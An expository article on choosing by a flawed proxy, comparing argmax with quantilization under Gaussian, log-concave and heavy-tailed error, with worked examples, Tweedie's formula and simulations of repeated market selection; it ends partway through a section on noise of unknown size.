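# Argmax or quantilization: how the tails of a proxy's errors decide which yields more true value

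## What does it mean to choose by a proxy, and what is being compared?

Choosing by a proxy means picking from a set of options by a measurable score because the chooser cannot observe the quality she wants. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, lists test scores as a proxy for education, step counts for health and GDP for welfare. Economists sum up the danger in Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The law is qualitative, so it doesn't specify how hard a chooser should select on a flawed score.

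Suppose a foundation has 1,000 proposed projects and money for one. It runs a small trial of each and scores the results. Each score reflects partly what the project would achieve at full scale and partly luck, such as an unusually keen trial site or a data entry error. The foundation could fund the top scorer, or it could shortlist the ten best and draw lots. If luck only ever changes scores a little, the lottery makes little sense, because it throws away the ranking within the shortlist. But if about one trial in a thousand goes badly wrong and returns an absurdly high score, the top scorer has a better than even chance of being such a trial. If there is only one botched trial, a lottery among the ten best would pick it only one time in ten.

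### Value, proxy and error

Let V be the true value of a candidate, which the chooser wants but cannot see, and let U be the proxy, the score she can see. The error is X = U − V, so U = V + X. A project with true value 2 and a trial score of 5 has an error of 3. The equation U = V + X holds for any score and any value, so assumptions enter only with what one says about X.

The base distribution is the distribution candidates come from before anyone selects among them. For the foundation, it is the usual mix of proposals. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies the same set-up to language models. The candidates are the replies a model might write, the proxy is a second model that predicts human ratings, and the base distribution is how the first model writes before any training against those ratings.

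### Rules for choosing

The simplest rule is argmax, which picks the candidate with the highest score. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) treat argmax as the simplest model of optimization and most other optimization as a variant of it. When the candidates are n draws from the base distribution, argmax is also called best-of-n.

Jessica Taylor proposed the main alternative, the quantilizer, while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. A q-quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution, ranked by the proxy. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor meant it as an error-tolerant replacement for maximizing, and she proved that a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times that of drawing from the base distribution.

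"At random" here means in proportion to the base distribution. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the exact procedure. A q-quantilizer goes down the ranking until the candidates it has passed make up a share q of the base distribution. Each candidate above that point gets its base probability divided by q, the candidate on the boundary gets the remaining probability, and those below get none. If the three highest-scoring candidates make up 4%, 3% and 8% of the base distribution, a 0.1-quantilizer picks them with probabilities 40%, 30% and 30%. The third gets only 30% because only 3 points of its 8% fall within the top tenth. For the foundation, where each of the 1,000 projects counts equally, a 0.01-quantilizer is the lottery among the ten highest-ranked projects.

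With q = 1 a quantilizer copies the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches argmax. Selection strength is how far a rule concentrates on high scores. Lowering q strengthens selection, as does raising n in best-of-n. Another family of rules shifts probability towards high scores but applies a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the base distribution, and weakening that penalty has the same effect.

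### How rare are extreme errors?

The outcome of the botched trial depended on how often a very large error occurs. Distributions that look alike in the middle can differ enormously in how often they produce one. We can compare a standard Gaussian (mean 0, standard deviation 1), an exponential distribution with P(X > x) = e^(−x), and a power law with P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x of at least 1.

| Distribution | Chance of exceeding 5 | Chance of exceeding 10 |
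|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Exponential | 1 in 148 | 1 in 22,026 |
| Power law | 1 in 125 | 1 in 1,000 |

The exponential and the power law have similar chances of exceeding 5. At 10, the power law's chance is 22 times the exponential's, and the Gaussian's is negligible. Each doubling of the threshold divides the power law's chance by 8, but it divides the other two chances by increasingly large factors. A thousand draws from the power law will contain, on average, one value above 10. The power law's standard deviation is 0.87, slightly less than the Gaussian's, so comparing standard deviations does not reveal its heavier tail.

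Kwa and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed if e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every t > 0. This means its tail falls more slowly than every exponential. The power law qualifies because e^(tx)/x³ goes to infinity for every t > 0. The lognormal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is Gaussian, also qualifies. A distribution is light-tailed if its tail falls at least as fast as some exponential. The Gaussian is light-tailed, and so is the exponential, which is the borderline case.

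Strictly speaking, no real score is heavy-tailed, because its range is limited. A trial graded out of 100 cannot score above 100, and a language model that takes texts of limited length has only finitely many possible inputs. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed when it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers.

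Log-concavity is easy to confuse with light tails. A density is log-concave if its logarithm never curves upward. The Gaussian is log-concave because the logarithm of its density is a downward parabola. The exponential is too, because the logarithm of its density is a straight line. The power law above, with density 3/x⁴, is not log-concave, because its logarithm curves upward, flattening out as x grows. Every log-concave density has light tails, but some light-tailed densities are not log-concave, because log-concavity constrains the whole shape and not only the far extremes. For example, an even mixture of two Gaussians centred at −3 and 3 has light tails, but the dip in the middle breaks log-concavity.

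### What the comparison assumes

The first of two simplifying assumptions is that the candidates are independent draws from the same base distribution, so one project's score carries no information about another project's value. This would be false if a single careless team ran fifty of the foundation's trials, because a suspicious score in one would cast doubt on the other forty-nine.

The second assumption is that the error is independent of the true value, so good and bad projects face the same distribution of luck. This is a much stronger assumption. Kwa and colleagues need it for several of their theorems, but say that it seems to fail in practice. An example from Neth shows how badly it can fail. Neth's planner values happiness and beauty equally, has limited resources, and can measure only happiness. Starting from 3 units of each, she maximizes happiness and ends with about 4.25 units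 of it and no beauty, so the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. The error here involves no luck. It is the negative of the beauty that the score leaves out, so it depends on the true value by construction. Dependent error needs separate treatment, but independent error, where the proxy's mistakes are pure noise, is enough to produce both answers to the question of how hard to select.

### The conditional mean curve

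The distributions of V and X affect the choice through a single function, m(u) = E[V | U = u], which is the average true value of candidates whose proxy score is u. One could estimate m(u) by measuring the true value of many candidates that scored about u and taking the mean.

Now consider any rule at all that has only the scores to go on. It looks at n scores and picks a candidate, perhaps with some randomness of its own. Because the candidates are independent, the other scores add nothing to what a candidate's own score reveals about it, so its expected true value is m of that score. Averaging over the rule's picks, and then over the sets of scores it might face, gives

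expected true value of the pick = E[m(score of the pick)].

So a rule's yield is the average height of the curve m over the scores it selects. Argmax, quantilizers and KL-penalized selection differ only in which scores they land on. (This step uses the independence of candidates and not the independence of error and value. The latter affects the shape of m.)

If m rises everywhere, the highest-scoring candidate in any set also has the highest expected true value, so argmax is the best rule. For example, if m(u) = u/2 and three candidates score 1, 4 and 12, their expected true values are 0.5, 2 and 6. Argmax gets 6 in expectation, while drawing one of the three at random gets about 2.8.

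Suppose instead that m rises and then falls, because a score of 12 is nearly always a fluke. Let the expected true values be 0.5, 1.6 and 0.1. Argmax now gets 0.1, while the random draw gets 0.73 even though it barely selects for a high score.

Argmax can still be the better choice even if m eventually falls. If m starts falling only at a score of 12 and the foundation's 1,000 trials hardly ever produce a score above 8, argmax almost never picks a score in the range where m falls. Which rule yields more true value depends on where m starts falling, how far it falls, and how often each rule picks a score beyond that point.

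### Overstated winners and wrong choices

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimated value is worth less on average than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased, because choosing the highest estimate tends to pick one that erred upwards. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent standard Gaussian error. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With 30 options the average shortfall would be about 2, and with 1,000 about 3.2.

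In this example all the options are worth the same, so no rule could have done better than taking the top scorer. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the general point in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate of what the choice will bring, and that the decision itself may still be good. In his version of the problem, a chooser faces many separate situations and picks the better-looking of two options in each. Even if she chooses as well as she can, she will overrate the whole plan if she adds up the estimates that guided her.

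*Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results in the original paper. It reports both the expected disappointment, which is how far the top score overstates its option's true value on average, and the probability that this option is really the best. The simulations set the options' true values a distance Δ apart. As Δ goes from 0 to 0.4, the expected disappointment falls only from 0.85 to 0.78, but the probability of a correct choice rises from a third to a half. At Δ = 1 the top score still overstates by 0.54 on average (the original paper gave 0.22), and it picks out the best option 73% of the time. If the chooser has only the scores to tell the options apart, no other rule finds the best one more often than choosing the top scorer.

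The expected overstatement is the average of u − m(u) over the selected scores, while the yield is the average of m(u). Suppose m(u) = u/10. A winner with a score of 10 is then worth 1 on average, so the score overstates its value by 9. That makes the score a poor forecast, but argmax is still the best rule available because m rises everywhere. Now suppose instead that candidates scoring 2 are worth 1.9 on average and candidates scoring 2.5 are worth 1.8. The overstatement at the top is only 0.7, but picking the top scorer yields less on average than picking a candidate that scores 2.

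Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink the estimates by Bayesian methods. Where every candidate faces the same error distribution and m rises, shrinking lowers the forecasts but doesn't change the ranking, so the foundation funds the same project and expects less from it. If some trials are known to be much noisier than others, shrinking can also reorder the candidates, because it discounts the noisy ones more. A foundation that looks back over ten years of grants and finds that nearly every winner fell short of its trial score has learned how much to discount the scores. To learn whether it should have stopped funding top scorers, it would have to compare them with lower-scoring projects that it had also funded.

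## Why does argmax win when the error is Gaussian?

Argmax is the best rule whenever the conditional mean curve m(u) rises everywhere. With Gaussian value and independent Gaussian error, m is a straight rising line.

### The straight line

Let V and X be independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variances Var(V) and Var(X). A candidate with score u and true value v must have had an error of u − v. By Bayes' rule, the density of v given the score is proportional to the density of that value times the density of that error:

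exp(−v² / 2Var(V)) · exp(−(u − v)² / 2Var(X)).

The exponent is a quadratic in v, so this is another Gaussian, and its mean is the v that makes the exponent largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives v/Var(V) = (u − v)/Var(X), and solving for v gives

m(u) = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If the candidates average μ instead of 0, the same fraction applies to the score's distance from μ. The lecture notes *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) give the result as a weighted average of the prior mean and the observed signal. They also state that the remaining uncertainty is the same whatever the signal, so a chooser who sees a score of 6 is as unsure about the true value as one who sees a score of 1.

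When the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. Suppose the foundation's projects and its trial luck both have variance 1, and one project scores 6. On average such a project is worth 3. Gaussian tails make it very unlikely that the score is all luck. For an average project with an error of 6, the expression above equals e^(−18). For a project worth 3 with an error of 3, it equals e^(−9), which is about 8,000 times larger. An unusually good project with unusually good luck is therefore much more likely than an average project with extremely good luck. On average, half of every extra point of score is value, so a project with a higher score always has a higher expected value.

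When all the trials are equally noisy, the fraction is positive and the same for every project, so shrinking the scores doesn't change their ranking.

### A thousand candidates

The true value and the error each have variance 1, so the scores have variance 2 and standard deviation 1.414. The best of 1,000 draws from a standard Gaussian averages 3.241, so the winning score averages 3.241 × 1.414 = 4.58. The top 1% of a standard Gaussian averages 2.665 and the top 10% averages 1.755. Multiplying these by 1.414 gives their average scores, and half of each average score is the yield in true value.

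| Rule | Average score of the pick | Average true value of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| Argmax of 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 3.77 | 1.88 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 2.48 | 1.24 |
| Random draw | 0 | 0 |

The quantilizer rows use the whole base distribution. Choosing at random from the ten best of a batch of 1,000 yields very slightly less true value than the 0.01-quantilizer, about 1.87.

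The argmax winner's true value is only half its score, but it is still higher than either quantilizer's. Argmax also has the largest shortfall, 2.29 points compared with 1.88 and 1.24 for the quantilizers. A foundation that chose the rule with the smallest shortfall would pick the 0.1-quantilizer and get the least true value of the three.

The best of the foundation's 1,000 projects is worth 3.24 on average, but argmax gets only about 71% of that because the foundation can't see true value directly. If two projects score 4.58 and 3.77, the higher scorer's true value is greater by 0.41 on average, but that difference has a standard deviation of 1, so the higher scorer is the better project only about 66% of the time.

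Noisier trials lower every yield without changing the order. If the error's standard deviation is 3 instead of 1, the slope of m drops to 0.1. The argmax winner then scores 10.25 and is worth 1.03, while the 0.01-quantilizer yields 0.84 and the 0.1-quantilizer 0.55. These are 18% and 46% below argmax, the same gaps as with the quieter trials, because the variances multiply all three yields by the same factor. Vaeth (2025) proves a more general version of this flattening in *Imprecision Attenuates Updating*, showing that if value and error both have symmetric log-concave densities, scaling up the error moves the estimate towards the average candidate at every score.

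### Why more candidates help so slowly

Under unit variances, argmax yields a true value of 1.09 from ten candidates, 1.77 from a hundred, 2.29 from a thousand and 3.44 from a million. Going from a thousand candidates to a million takes 1,000 times as much testing and yields 1.5 times as much true value.

The best of n draws is near the value that one draw in n exceeds. For a standard Gaussian, the chance of exceeding z falls roughly like e^(−z²/2). Setting this equal to 1/n gives z ≈ √(2 log n), where log is the natural logarithm. For n = 1,000 the formula gives 3.72, which is too high because it ignores a slowly varying factor in the tail, but its growth rate is right for large n. Each equal step up in score multiplies the number of candidates needed by a larger factor than the step before.

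The yield of a q-quantilizer on the base distribution depends only on q, not on the size of the pool, so comparing it with best-of-n can be misleading. The 0.01-quantilizer yields 1.88 and best-of-100 yields 1.77, because the quantilizer always lands in the top 1%, while the best of 100 random draws misses the top 1% about 37% of the time. Argmax is guaranteed to win only against rules that choose from the same candidates, and a comparison at equal KL divergence needs a separate analysis.

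### Any log-concave error will do

Very little of this depends on the error being Gaussian. If the error has a log-concave density and is independent of true value, m never falls, whatever the distribution of true value.

Suppose a candidate's true value is either v₁ or a higher value v₂, and let f be the density of the error. A candidate that scores u has an error of u − v₁ if its value is v₁ and u − v₂ if its value is v₂. The likelihood ratio in favour of the higher value is therefore f(u − v₂)/f(u − v₁).

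As u rises, the logarithm of the ratio changes at a rate equal to the slope of log f at u − v₂ minus its slope at u − v₁. Log-concavity means that the slope of log f never increases from left to right. Since u − v₂ lies to the left of u − v₁, the difference is never negative, and the ratio never falls. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. Saumard and Wellner (2014), in *Log-Concavity and Strong Log-Concavity*, list this property as equivalent to log-concavity for errors that add to the value.

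By Bayes' rule, the odds of the high value against the low one are the prior odds times this ratio, so for every pair of values they never fall either. Milgrom (1981) extends this result from pairs to the whole distribution in *Good News and Bad News*. Milgrom fixes a threshold and adds up the odds over all pairs of values on opposite sides of it. This shows that the chance of exceeding any threshold never falls as the signal rises, so the mean can't fall.

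By Milgrom's result, a higher score raises the expectation of anything that increases with true value, not just the mean of true value. So argmax is still the best rule for a foundation that is averse to risk or values the tenth unit of benefit less than the first.

The theorem allows m to be flat, and the exponential distribution, the borderline log-concave case, can produce a flat stretch. Let V be 0 or 1 with equal chances and let the error be exponential with mean 1. Every candidate scoring below 1 has V = 0, because the error is never negative. Above 1, the likelihood ratio of V = 1 to V = 0 is e at every score, so m stays at e/(1 + e) = 0.73 however high the score goes. Argmax and a 0.1-quantilizer therefore yield the same expected value, 0.73. For a strictly log-concave error such as the Gaussian, m rises strictly as long as V varies.

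Bradley Efron proved a related theorem in 1965, and *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on ℝ²* (Saumard and Wellner, 2017) extends it to some dependent pairs. Efron showed that if value and error are independent and both log-concave, the expectation of each never falls as their sum rises. A higher score is then evidence of both more value and more luck. Milgrom's condition is more useful for choosing by a proxy because it places no restriction on the distribution of true value. Argmax would still be right if most projects were worthless and a few were enormous successes.

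### What happens without log-concavity

The converse also holds. If the error's density is not log-concave, there is a distribution of true value, with only two possible values, for which m falls somewhere. *Log-concave functions and transformations thereof* (Zou, 2025) proves this by showing how to construct such a distribution.

Suppose the error density f is continuous and positive on an interval but not log-concave there. Then the interval contains two errors a < b, with midpoint c, for which f(a) · f(b) > f(c)². Let the true value V be 0 or d with equal probability, where d is half the distance from a to b. A candidate that scores c had an error of c if V = 0 and of a if V = d, so the odds that V = d are f(a)/f(c). A candidate that scores b had an error of b if V = 0 and of c if V = d, so its odds are f(c)/f(b). The inequality makes the first odds larger, so the candidate with the lower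 score has the higher expected true value.

Suppose a trial office scores every project either 3 points too high or 3 points too low, plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, so its error is a light-tailed mixture of two Gaussians centred at −3 and 3. Each project is worth 0 or 3 with equal probability. Worthless projects then score near −3 or 3, and good ones near 0 or 6. A project that scores 0 is worth 2.93 on average, one that scores 3 is worth 0.07, and one that scores 6 is worth 2.97.

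Someone choosing between two candidates that score 0 and 3 should take the one that scores 0. But with 1,000 candidates, the top score will be well above 6, and argmax will almost certainly find a good project. A failure of log-concavity removes the guarantee that argmax is best for every set of candidates and every distribution of true value, but it doesn't by itself make argmax a bad rule.

### Tweedie's formula

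For Gaussian error there is a second route to the same conclusion, and it doesn't require the chooser to know the distribution of true value. Let p(u) be the density of the scores. Then

m(u) = u + Var(X) · (slope of log p at u).

This is Tweedie's formula, named after the statistician M. Tweedie. Herbert Robbins first reported it in 1956, according to *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011). The derivation starts from the fact that p(u) is an average, over all possible values v, of the Gaussian density of the error u − v. Differentiating that density with respect to u multiplies it by −(u − v)/Var(X). Averaging over v and dividing by p(u) then shows that the slope of log p at u equals −(u − m(u))/Var(X), which rearranges to the formula.

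If V is Gaussian too, log p is a parabola with slope −u/(Var(V) + Var(X)), and the formula gives the straight line. For other distributions of value, the curve bends. If true value follows the power law P(V > v) = 1/v³ and the error is standard Gaussian, the density of the scores falls like 1/u⁴ at high scores, so log p has a slope of about −4/u. A candidate scoring 10 is worth about 9.6 on average, and the chooser can take very high scores almost at face value.

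Differentiating the formula once more gives the slope of m as

m′(u) = Var(V | U = u) / Var(X).

A variance can't be negative, so m never falls. *Empirical Bayes for the Reluctant Frequentist* (2024) draws the same conclusion from its derivation of the formula. m is steep where candidates with the same score differ a lot in true value, and nearly flat where they differ little.

In practice a chooser has to estimate p from the scores. *Two Modeling Strategies for Empirical Bayes Estimation* (2014) does this with data from an experiment comparing gene activity in 52 prostate cancer patients and 50 healthy controls. Tweedie's formula reduced the largest test statistic from 5.29 to 4.09. A researcher who could follow up only one gene would still choose the same one after this correction, but would expect less from it.

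An estimate of m can fall as the score rises, even though the true m can't when the error is independent and Gaussian. *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) points out that the formula is an identity only if the scores really came from some distribution of true values plus Gaussian error. Some statisticians apply the formula to smoothed scores and call the result a posterior mean, although the smoothed curve may not correspond to any distribution of true value. *Too Much Good News is Bad News* (2026), an essay on outliers by the economist Tom Cunningham, lists a case in which m falls because log p curves downward more sharply than 1/Var(X) allows. The algebra is correct, but no distribution of true value can produce such scores with independent Gaussian error, because the conditional variance would have to be negative. So a foundation that finds m falling in its estimates has either smoothed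 its data badly or assumed the wrong kind of error.

### The price of a quantilizer

Milgrom also proves a result about ranges of signals that applies to quantilizers. If one range of scores has a higher lower end than another, and an upper end at least as high, then learning that a candidate falls in the first range is better news than learning that it falls in the second. The top 1% and the top 10% are two such ranges. So when the error is independent and log-concave, lowering q never reduces the expected true value of the pick, and when the error is Gaussian, lowering q always increases that value.

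Under these assumptions, quantilizing only reduces true value. With unit variances and 1,000 candidates, the 0.01-quantilizer yields 0.41 less than argmax, and the 0.1-quantilizer yields 1.05 less. The foundation gains nothing in return, because there are no disastrous candidates with high scores for the lottery to avoid.

The assumption of log-concavity is easy to break. Zou remarks that the sum of two log-concave densities need not be log-concave, and if a foundation's trials occasionally go badly wrong, the density of their errors is a sum of this kind. If 999 trials in 1,000 have Gaussian error with standard deviation 1, and the remaining one has Gaussian error with standard deviation 10, each kind of error has a log-concave density but the mixture does not.

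## How can heavy-tailed error make stronger selection worse?

Suppose again that true value has variance 1 and that one in 1,000 of the foundation's trials goes wrong and has Gaussian error with standard deviation 10 instead of 1. A project's true value is on average half its score if its trial was ordinary, and about a hundredth of its score if the trial was botched. The average true value at score u, m(u), therefore depends on how likely it is that a project with that score had a botched trial. That chance is 8% at a score of 5.1, about even at 6, and over 99% at 8. As a result, m(u) rises to 2.36 at a score of 5.1 and then falls steeply, to only 0.08 at a score of 8.

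Among 1,000 projects, a botched trial produces the top score about 28% of the time. Argmax yields a true value of 1.69, down from 2.29 when every trial ran properly, and the 0.01-quantilizer yields 1.83, down from 1.88. One bad trial in a thousand is enough to put the quantilizer ahead. The error here is still light-tailed, because it is a mixture of two Gaussians. A heavy-tailed error does more damage, and one such case can be worked out by hand.

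### Good projects, useless projects and Cauchy error

Suppose half the projects are useless (V = 0) and half are good (V = 1), and the error follows the Cauchy distribution, with density f(x) = 1/(π(1 + x²)). Near the middle, this density is bell-shaped like the Gaussian's. But for large x, the probability that the error exceeds x falls only about as fast as 1/x, and the error exceeds 10 about one time in 32. The tail is so heavy that the distribution has no mean.

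A project that scores u is either useless with an error of u or good with an error of u − 1. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is good is

m(u) = f(u − 1) / (f(u − 1) + f(u)) = (1 + u²) / (2u² − 2u + 3).

The chance m is 33% at a score of 0 and 67% at a score of 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives u² − u − 1 = 0, so m peaks at u = 1.618, where it is 72.4%. It then falls to 67% at a score of 3, 55% at 10 and 50.5% at 100. A project that scores 100 is hardly a better bet than one chosen by coin toss, and a much worse bet than one that scores 1.

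The table compares the chance of picking a good project under Cauchy error and under standard Gaussian error.

| Rule | Cauchy error | Gaussian error |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 50% | 50% |
| Random draw from the top 37.5% | 66.7% | 74% |
| Random draw from the top 10% | 57.4% | 87% |
| Random draw from the top 1% | 50.8% | 95% |
| Argmax of 1,000 | 50.2% | 97% |

Each step up in selection strength helps under Gaussian error, but under Cauchy error a mild quantilizer helps a good deal and anything stricter loses some of that gain. The top 10% begins at a score of 3.65, which is already past the peak of m, and the top 1% begins at about 32. The winner among 1,000 projects typically scores around 460.

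The best quantilizer here has q = 0.375, which accepts every score above 1. Candidates at that cutoff are good 66.7% of the time, the same as the average for everyone above it. Raising the cutoff therefore discards candidates who are better than the average of those who remain. A chooser who knew the curve could aim for scores near 1.618, but that amounts to correcting the proxy.

Best-of-n selection shows the same rise and fall. The higher-scoring of two projects is good 57% of the time. The chance that the top scorer is good peaks at about 63% with five projects, then falls to 61% with ten and 52% with a hundred. A foundation that had to fund the top scorer would do better to test five projects than a thousand.

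The Cauchy is an extreme case. Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom has a tail that falls as 1/x³, like the power law's. With that error, a random draw from the top 10% is good 73% of the time, one from the top 1% is good 64% of the time, and the best of 1,000 is good 58% of the time. The losses are smaller than with Cauchy error and begin at stronger selection, but the three rules still rank in the reverse of their Gaussian order.

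When the error is independent of true value, a more valuable candidate is at least as likely as a less valuable one to clear any cutoff or get the top score. So in all these cases, argmax and quantilizers still yield at least as much true value on average as a random draw from the base distribution, though extreme selection can lose everything that milder selection would have gained.

### Why a huge score points to a huge error

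Consider a project that scores 100. If it is useless, its error was 100, and if it is good, its error was 99. Both errors are very rare, but under a Cauchy distribution an error of 99 is only 1.02 times as likely as an error of 100, so the odds that the project is good are 1.02 to 1. Under a Gaussian, the smaller error is e^(99.5) times as likely, so the project is almost certainly good.

At moderate scores the Cauchy behaves more like the Gaussian. An error of 1 is half as likely as an error of 0, so a score of 1 gives odds of 2 to 1 in favour of a good project. Log-concavity guarantees that m never falls, but the Cauchy density is log-concave only between −1 and 1, where its logarithm curves downward. Everywhere else the logarithm curves upward.

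The same thing happens when true value varies continuously. Let V be Gaussian with mean 0. The derivation of Tweedie's formula works equally well with value and error exchanged, in which case it gives the average error at each score. Subtracting that from the score leaves

m(u) = −Var(V) · (slope of log p at u),

where p is again the density of the scores. So when true value is Gaussian, m falls exactly where log p curves upward, as Cunningham points out. If V has variance 1 and the error follows the power law P(X > x) = 1/x³, log p has a slope of about −4/u at high scores, and m(u) is about 4/u. A score of 10 is then worth about 0.4 on average and a score of 40 about 0.1. When it was the true value that followed the power law and the error that was Gaussian, a score of 10 was worth about 9.6. Either way the heavy-tailed part accounts for nearly all of an extreme score.

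Cunningham relates this to how sums of light-tailed and heavy-tailed parts differ. An extreme sum of light-tailed parts usually means that all of them are somewhat high, so a group of people with a high average height probably consists of tall people. When the parts are heavy-tailed, an extreme sum usually has one cause, so a group with a high average number of Twitter followers probably contains one celebrity. If value and error are both Gaussian, a score of 6 is, on average, three points of value and three of error. Under heavy-tailed error, a sufficiently extreme score usually comes from an ordinary project with one enormous error in its trial.

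### Fifty firms and a hundred rounds of selection

Selection often happens in repeated rounds, as when markets drive out the weakest firms each year. *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) simulates an industry of 50 firms. Each firm has a skill of 0 or 1, with equal chance, and an amount of luck that it keeps for life. Its performance is the sum of the two. In every period, new firms with fresh skill and luck replace the worst-performing 10%.

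When luck is Gaussian, the share of skilled firms among survivors rises over the 100 periods. When luck follows a Cauchy distribution (a t-distribution with one degree of freedom), the share rises at first and then falls back to nearly 50%. In the Cauchy case, firms that have survived 100 periods are less likely to be skilled than firms that have survived 20, so an observer who wanted to learn good practice would do better to study the younger survivors.

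In a single cohort with no newcomers, the survivors after t rounds are the top 0.9^t of the cohort, so repeated selection on lasting luck is a quantilizer with a shrinking q. After nine rounds 39% of the firms remain, which is close to the best possible cutoff, and about 67% of them are skilled. After 22 rounds 10% remain, and 57% of them are skilled. After 44 rounds 1% remain, and 51% of them are skilled. Average performance rises the whole time, so someone who followed only the proxy would see steady progress.

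Denrell and colleagues trace the reversal to the hazard function of luck, which is the density of luck at x divided by the chance that luck exceeds x. It gives the rate at which surviving firms drop out as the cutoff rises. Raising the cutoff slightly above c eliminates unskilled firms whose luck is just above c and skilled firms whose luck is just above c − 1. The share of skilled firms therefore rises if the hazard is higher at c than at c − 1, because unskilled firms drop out faster, and falls if it is lower.

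The Gaussian's hazard rises everywhere, so raising the cutoff always increases the share of skilled firms. The Cauchy's hazard rises and then falls. It is 0.64 at both 0 and 1, so the share of skilled firms peaks at a cutoff of 1. At a cutoff of 3.65, the hazard is 0.26 for unskilled firms and 0.35 for skilled ones. The unskilled firms that remain needed great luck to get that far, and many of them are well above the cutoff, while many skilled firms are only just above it.

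Denrell and colleagues list the lognormal and the inverse Gaussian among the other distributions whose hazard eventually falls. The inverse Gaussian is light-tailed, because its tail is exponential. Its hazard falls only to a positive constant, so the share of skilled firms drops from its peak but levels off above 50%. The share returns to 50% only if the luck has a tail heavy enough to satisfy a limit condition that Denrell and colleagues also derive.

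Even an error with a strict upper bound can make a stricter cutoff worse. Lagziel and Lehrer proved that for any bounded true value there is some error for which raising the cutoff lowers the average value of those who pass. Heinsalu (2019), in *Reversals of signal-posterior monotonicity imply a bias of screening*, strengthens their theorem. In Heinsalu's construction, two-thirds of candidates have an error spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the rest have an error of exactly 2. If V is 0 or 1 with equal chance, every good candidate scores at least 1, but only a third of the useless ones do, so 75% of those who pass a cutoff of 1 are good. A cutoff of 2 admits only candidates with the large error, who make up a third of each kind, so only 50% of those who pass are good. Above 2 the share is 100%, because no useless candidate can score that high, so argmax is still safe in a large pool.

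The share of skilled firms still falls under most changes to the simulation. When Denrell and colleagues let new firms copy a survivor's skill, the share eventually fell at copying probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9, but not when every newcomer copied. They also made survival random, with better performers more likely to survive. The share still fell when the odds depended strongly on performance, but it rose to a plateau when the dependence was weak. With a fixed cutoff instead of a relative one, the share did not fall at all, because the bar for survival no longer rose. All three results fit the cohort arithmetic, since the share declines only if selection keeps moving further into the tail.

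### When luck starts afresh

Denrell and colleagues reran the simulation but had every firm draw new luck in every period. The share of skilled firms then rose steadily under Cauchy as well as Gaussian luck. They prove that this holds for any continuous distribution of luck, provided the draws are independent.

A firm that survives 44 rounds has passed only one very severe test if its luck is fixed, but 44 separate tests if its luck is redrawn each round. With redrawn luck, the early tests have moderate cutoffs, which separate skilled from unskilled firms well. When a project's trial has Cauchy error, a good project scores above 1 half the time and a useless one a quarter of the time. Starting from even odds, passing one trial makes the odds 2 to 1 that the project is good. Each further independent pass doubles them, so after five passes they are 32 to 1, or 97%. Argmax achieves the same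 probability among 1,000 projects under Gaussian error.

The foundation could do this with only about 1,635 trials by testing all 1,000 projects and then retesting only those that scored above 1, for up to five rounds. About 16 projects would remain, nearly all of them good. Averaging each project's five scores would not help, because the average of independent Cauchy errors has the same distribution as a single error. Retesting also fails if the source of error persists, for example if the same careless team runs every trial of a project. Denrell and colleagues also simulated luck that accumulates as a random walk, so that this year's performance carries over into next year's. In those simulations too, the share of skilled firms eventually fell if enough firms exited in each period.

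### Second best in the charts

Five years earlier, Denrell and Liu had reached a similar conclusion about individual performers by a different route. In many fields early success breeds more success, and the strength of this reinforcement varies from case to case. In Denrell's summary, extreme performance indicates strong rich-get-richer dynamics and not exceptional skill. According to the account of the 2012 paper in *A normative theory of luck* (2023), the model works when merit varies less between performers than the strength of reinforcement does. The top performers are then people whose early luck was strongly reinforced, and those just below them have the highest expected merit.

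The same article reports Liu's analysis of 8,297 pop acts that appeared in the US Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the Top 20 could expect their next single to peak between 40 and 45 on average. Acts that peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. A record label that signed only Top 20 acts would thus be paying for luck. However, the next single's position is a noisy measure of talent, and a label may care about more than the next single. *A normative theory of luck* also cites a study in which the highest earners had lower average cognitive ability than people who earned somewhat less. That is suggestive, but cognitive ability is only part of what makes someone good at a job.

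Reinforcement can also produce a dip in the middle of the range instead of a decline at the top. Denrell and Liu, in *The Outcome-Quality Dip*, ask whether an informed observer should expect products with a higher market share to have lower average quality. *A normative theory of luck* reports an exploratory survey of management and psychology scholars in which votes for a paper's impact could fall as citations rose among moderately highly cited papers, especially in management. The article attributes the dip to mediocre papers whose early luck received a strong boost, for example from a famous co-author.

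### Noise of unknown size

The problem arises when an observer doesn't know how strongly luck was reinforced in each case, and so can't discount each success accordingly. Neyman (2023), in *How much do you believe your results?*, isolates this effect with an imaginary government programme that tests 2,000 health interventions. The interventions' true values are Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The trial noise is also Gaussian, with standard deviation 1 in half the trials and 3 in the other half.

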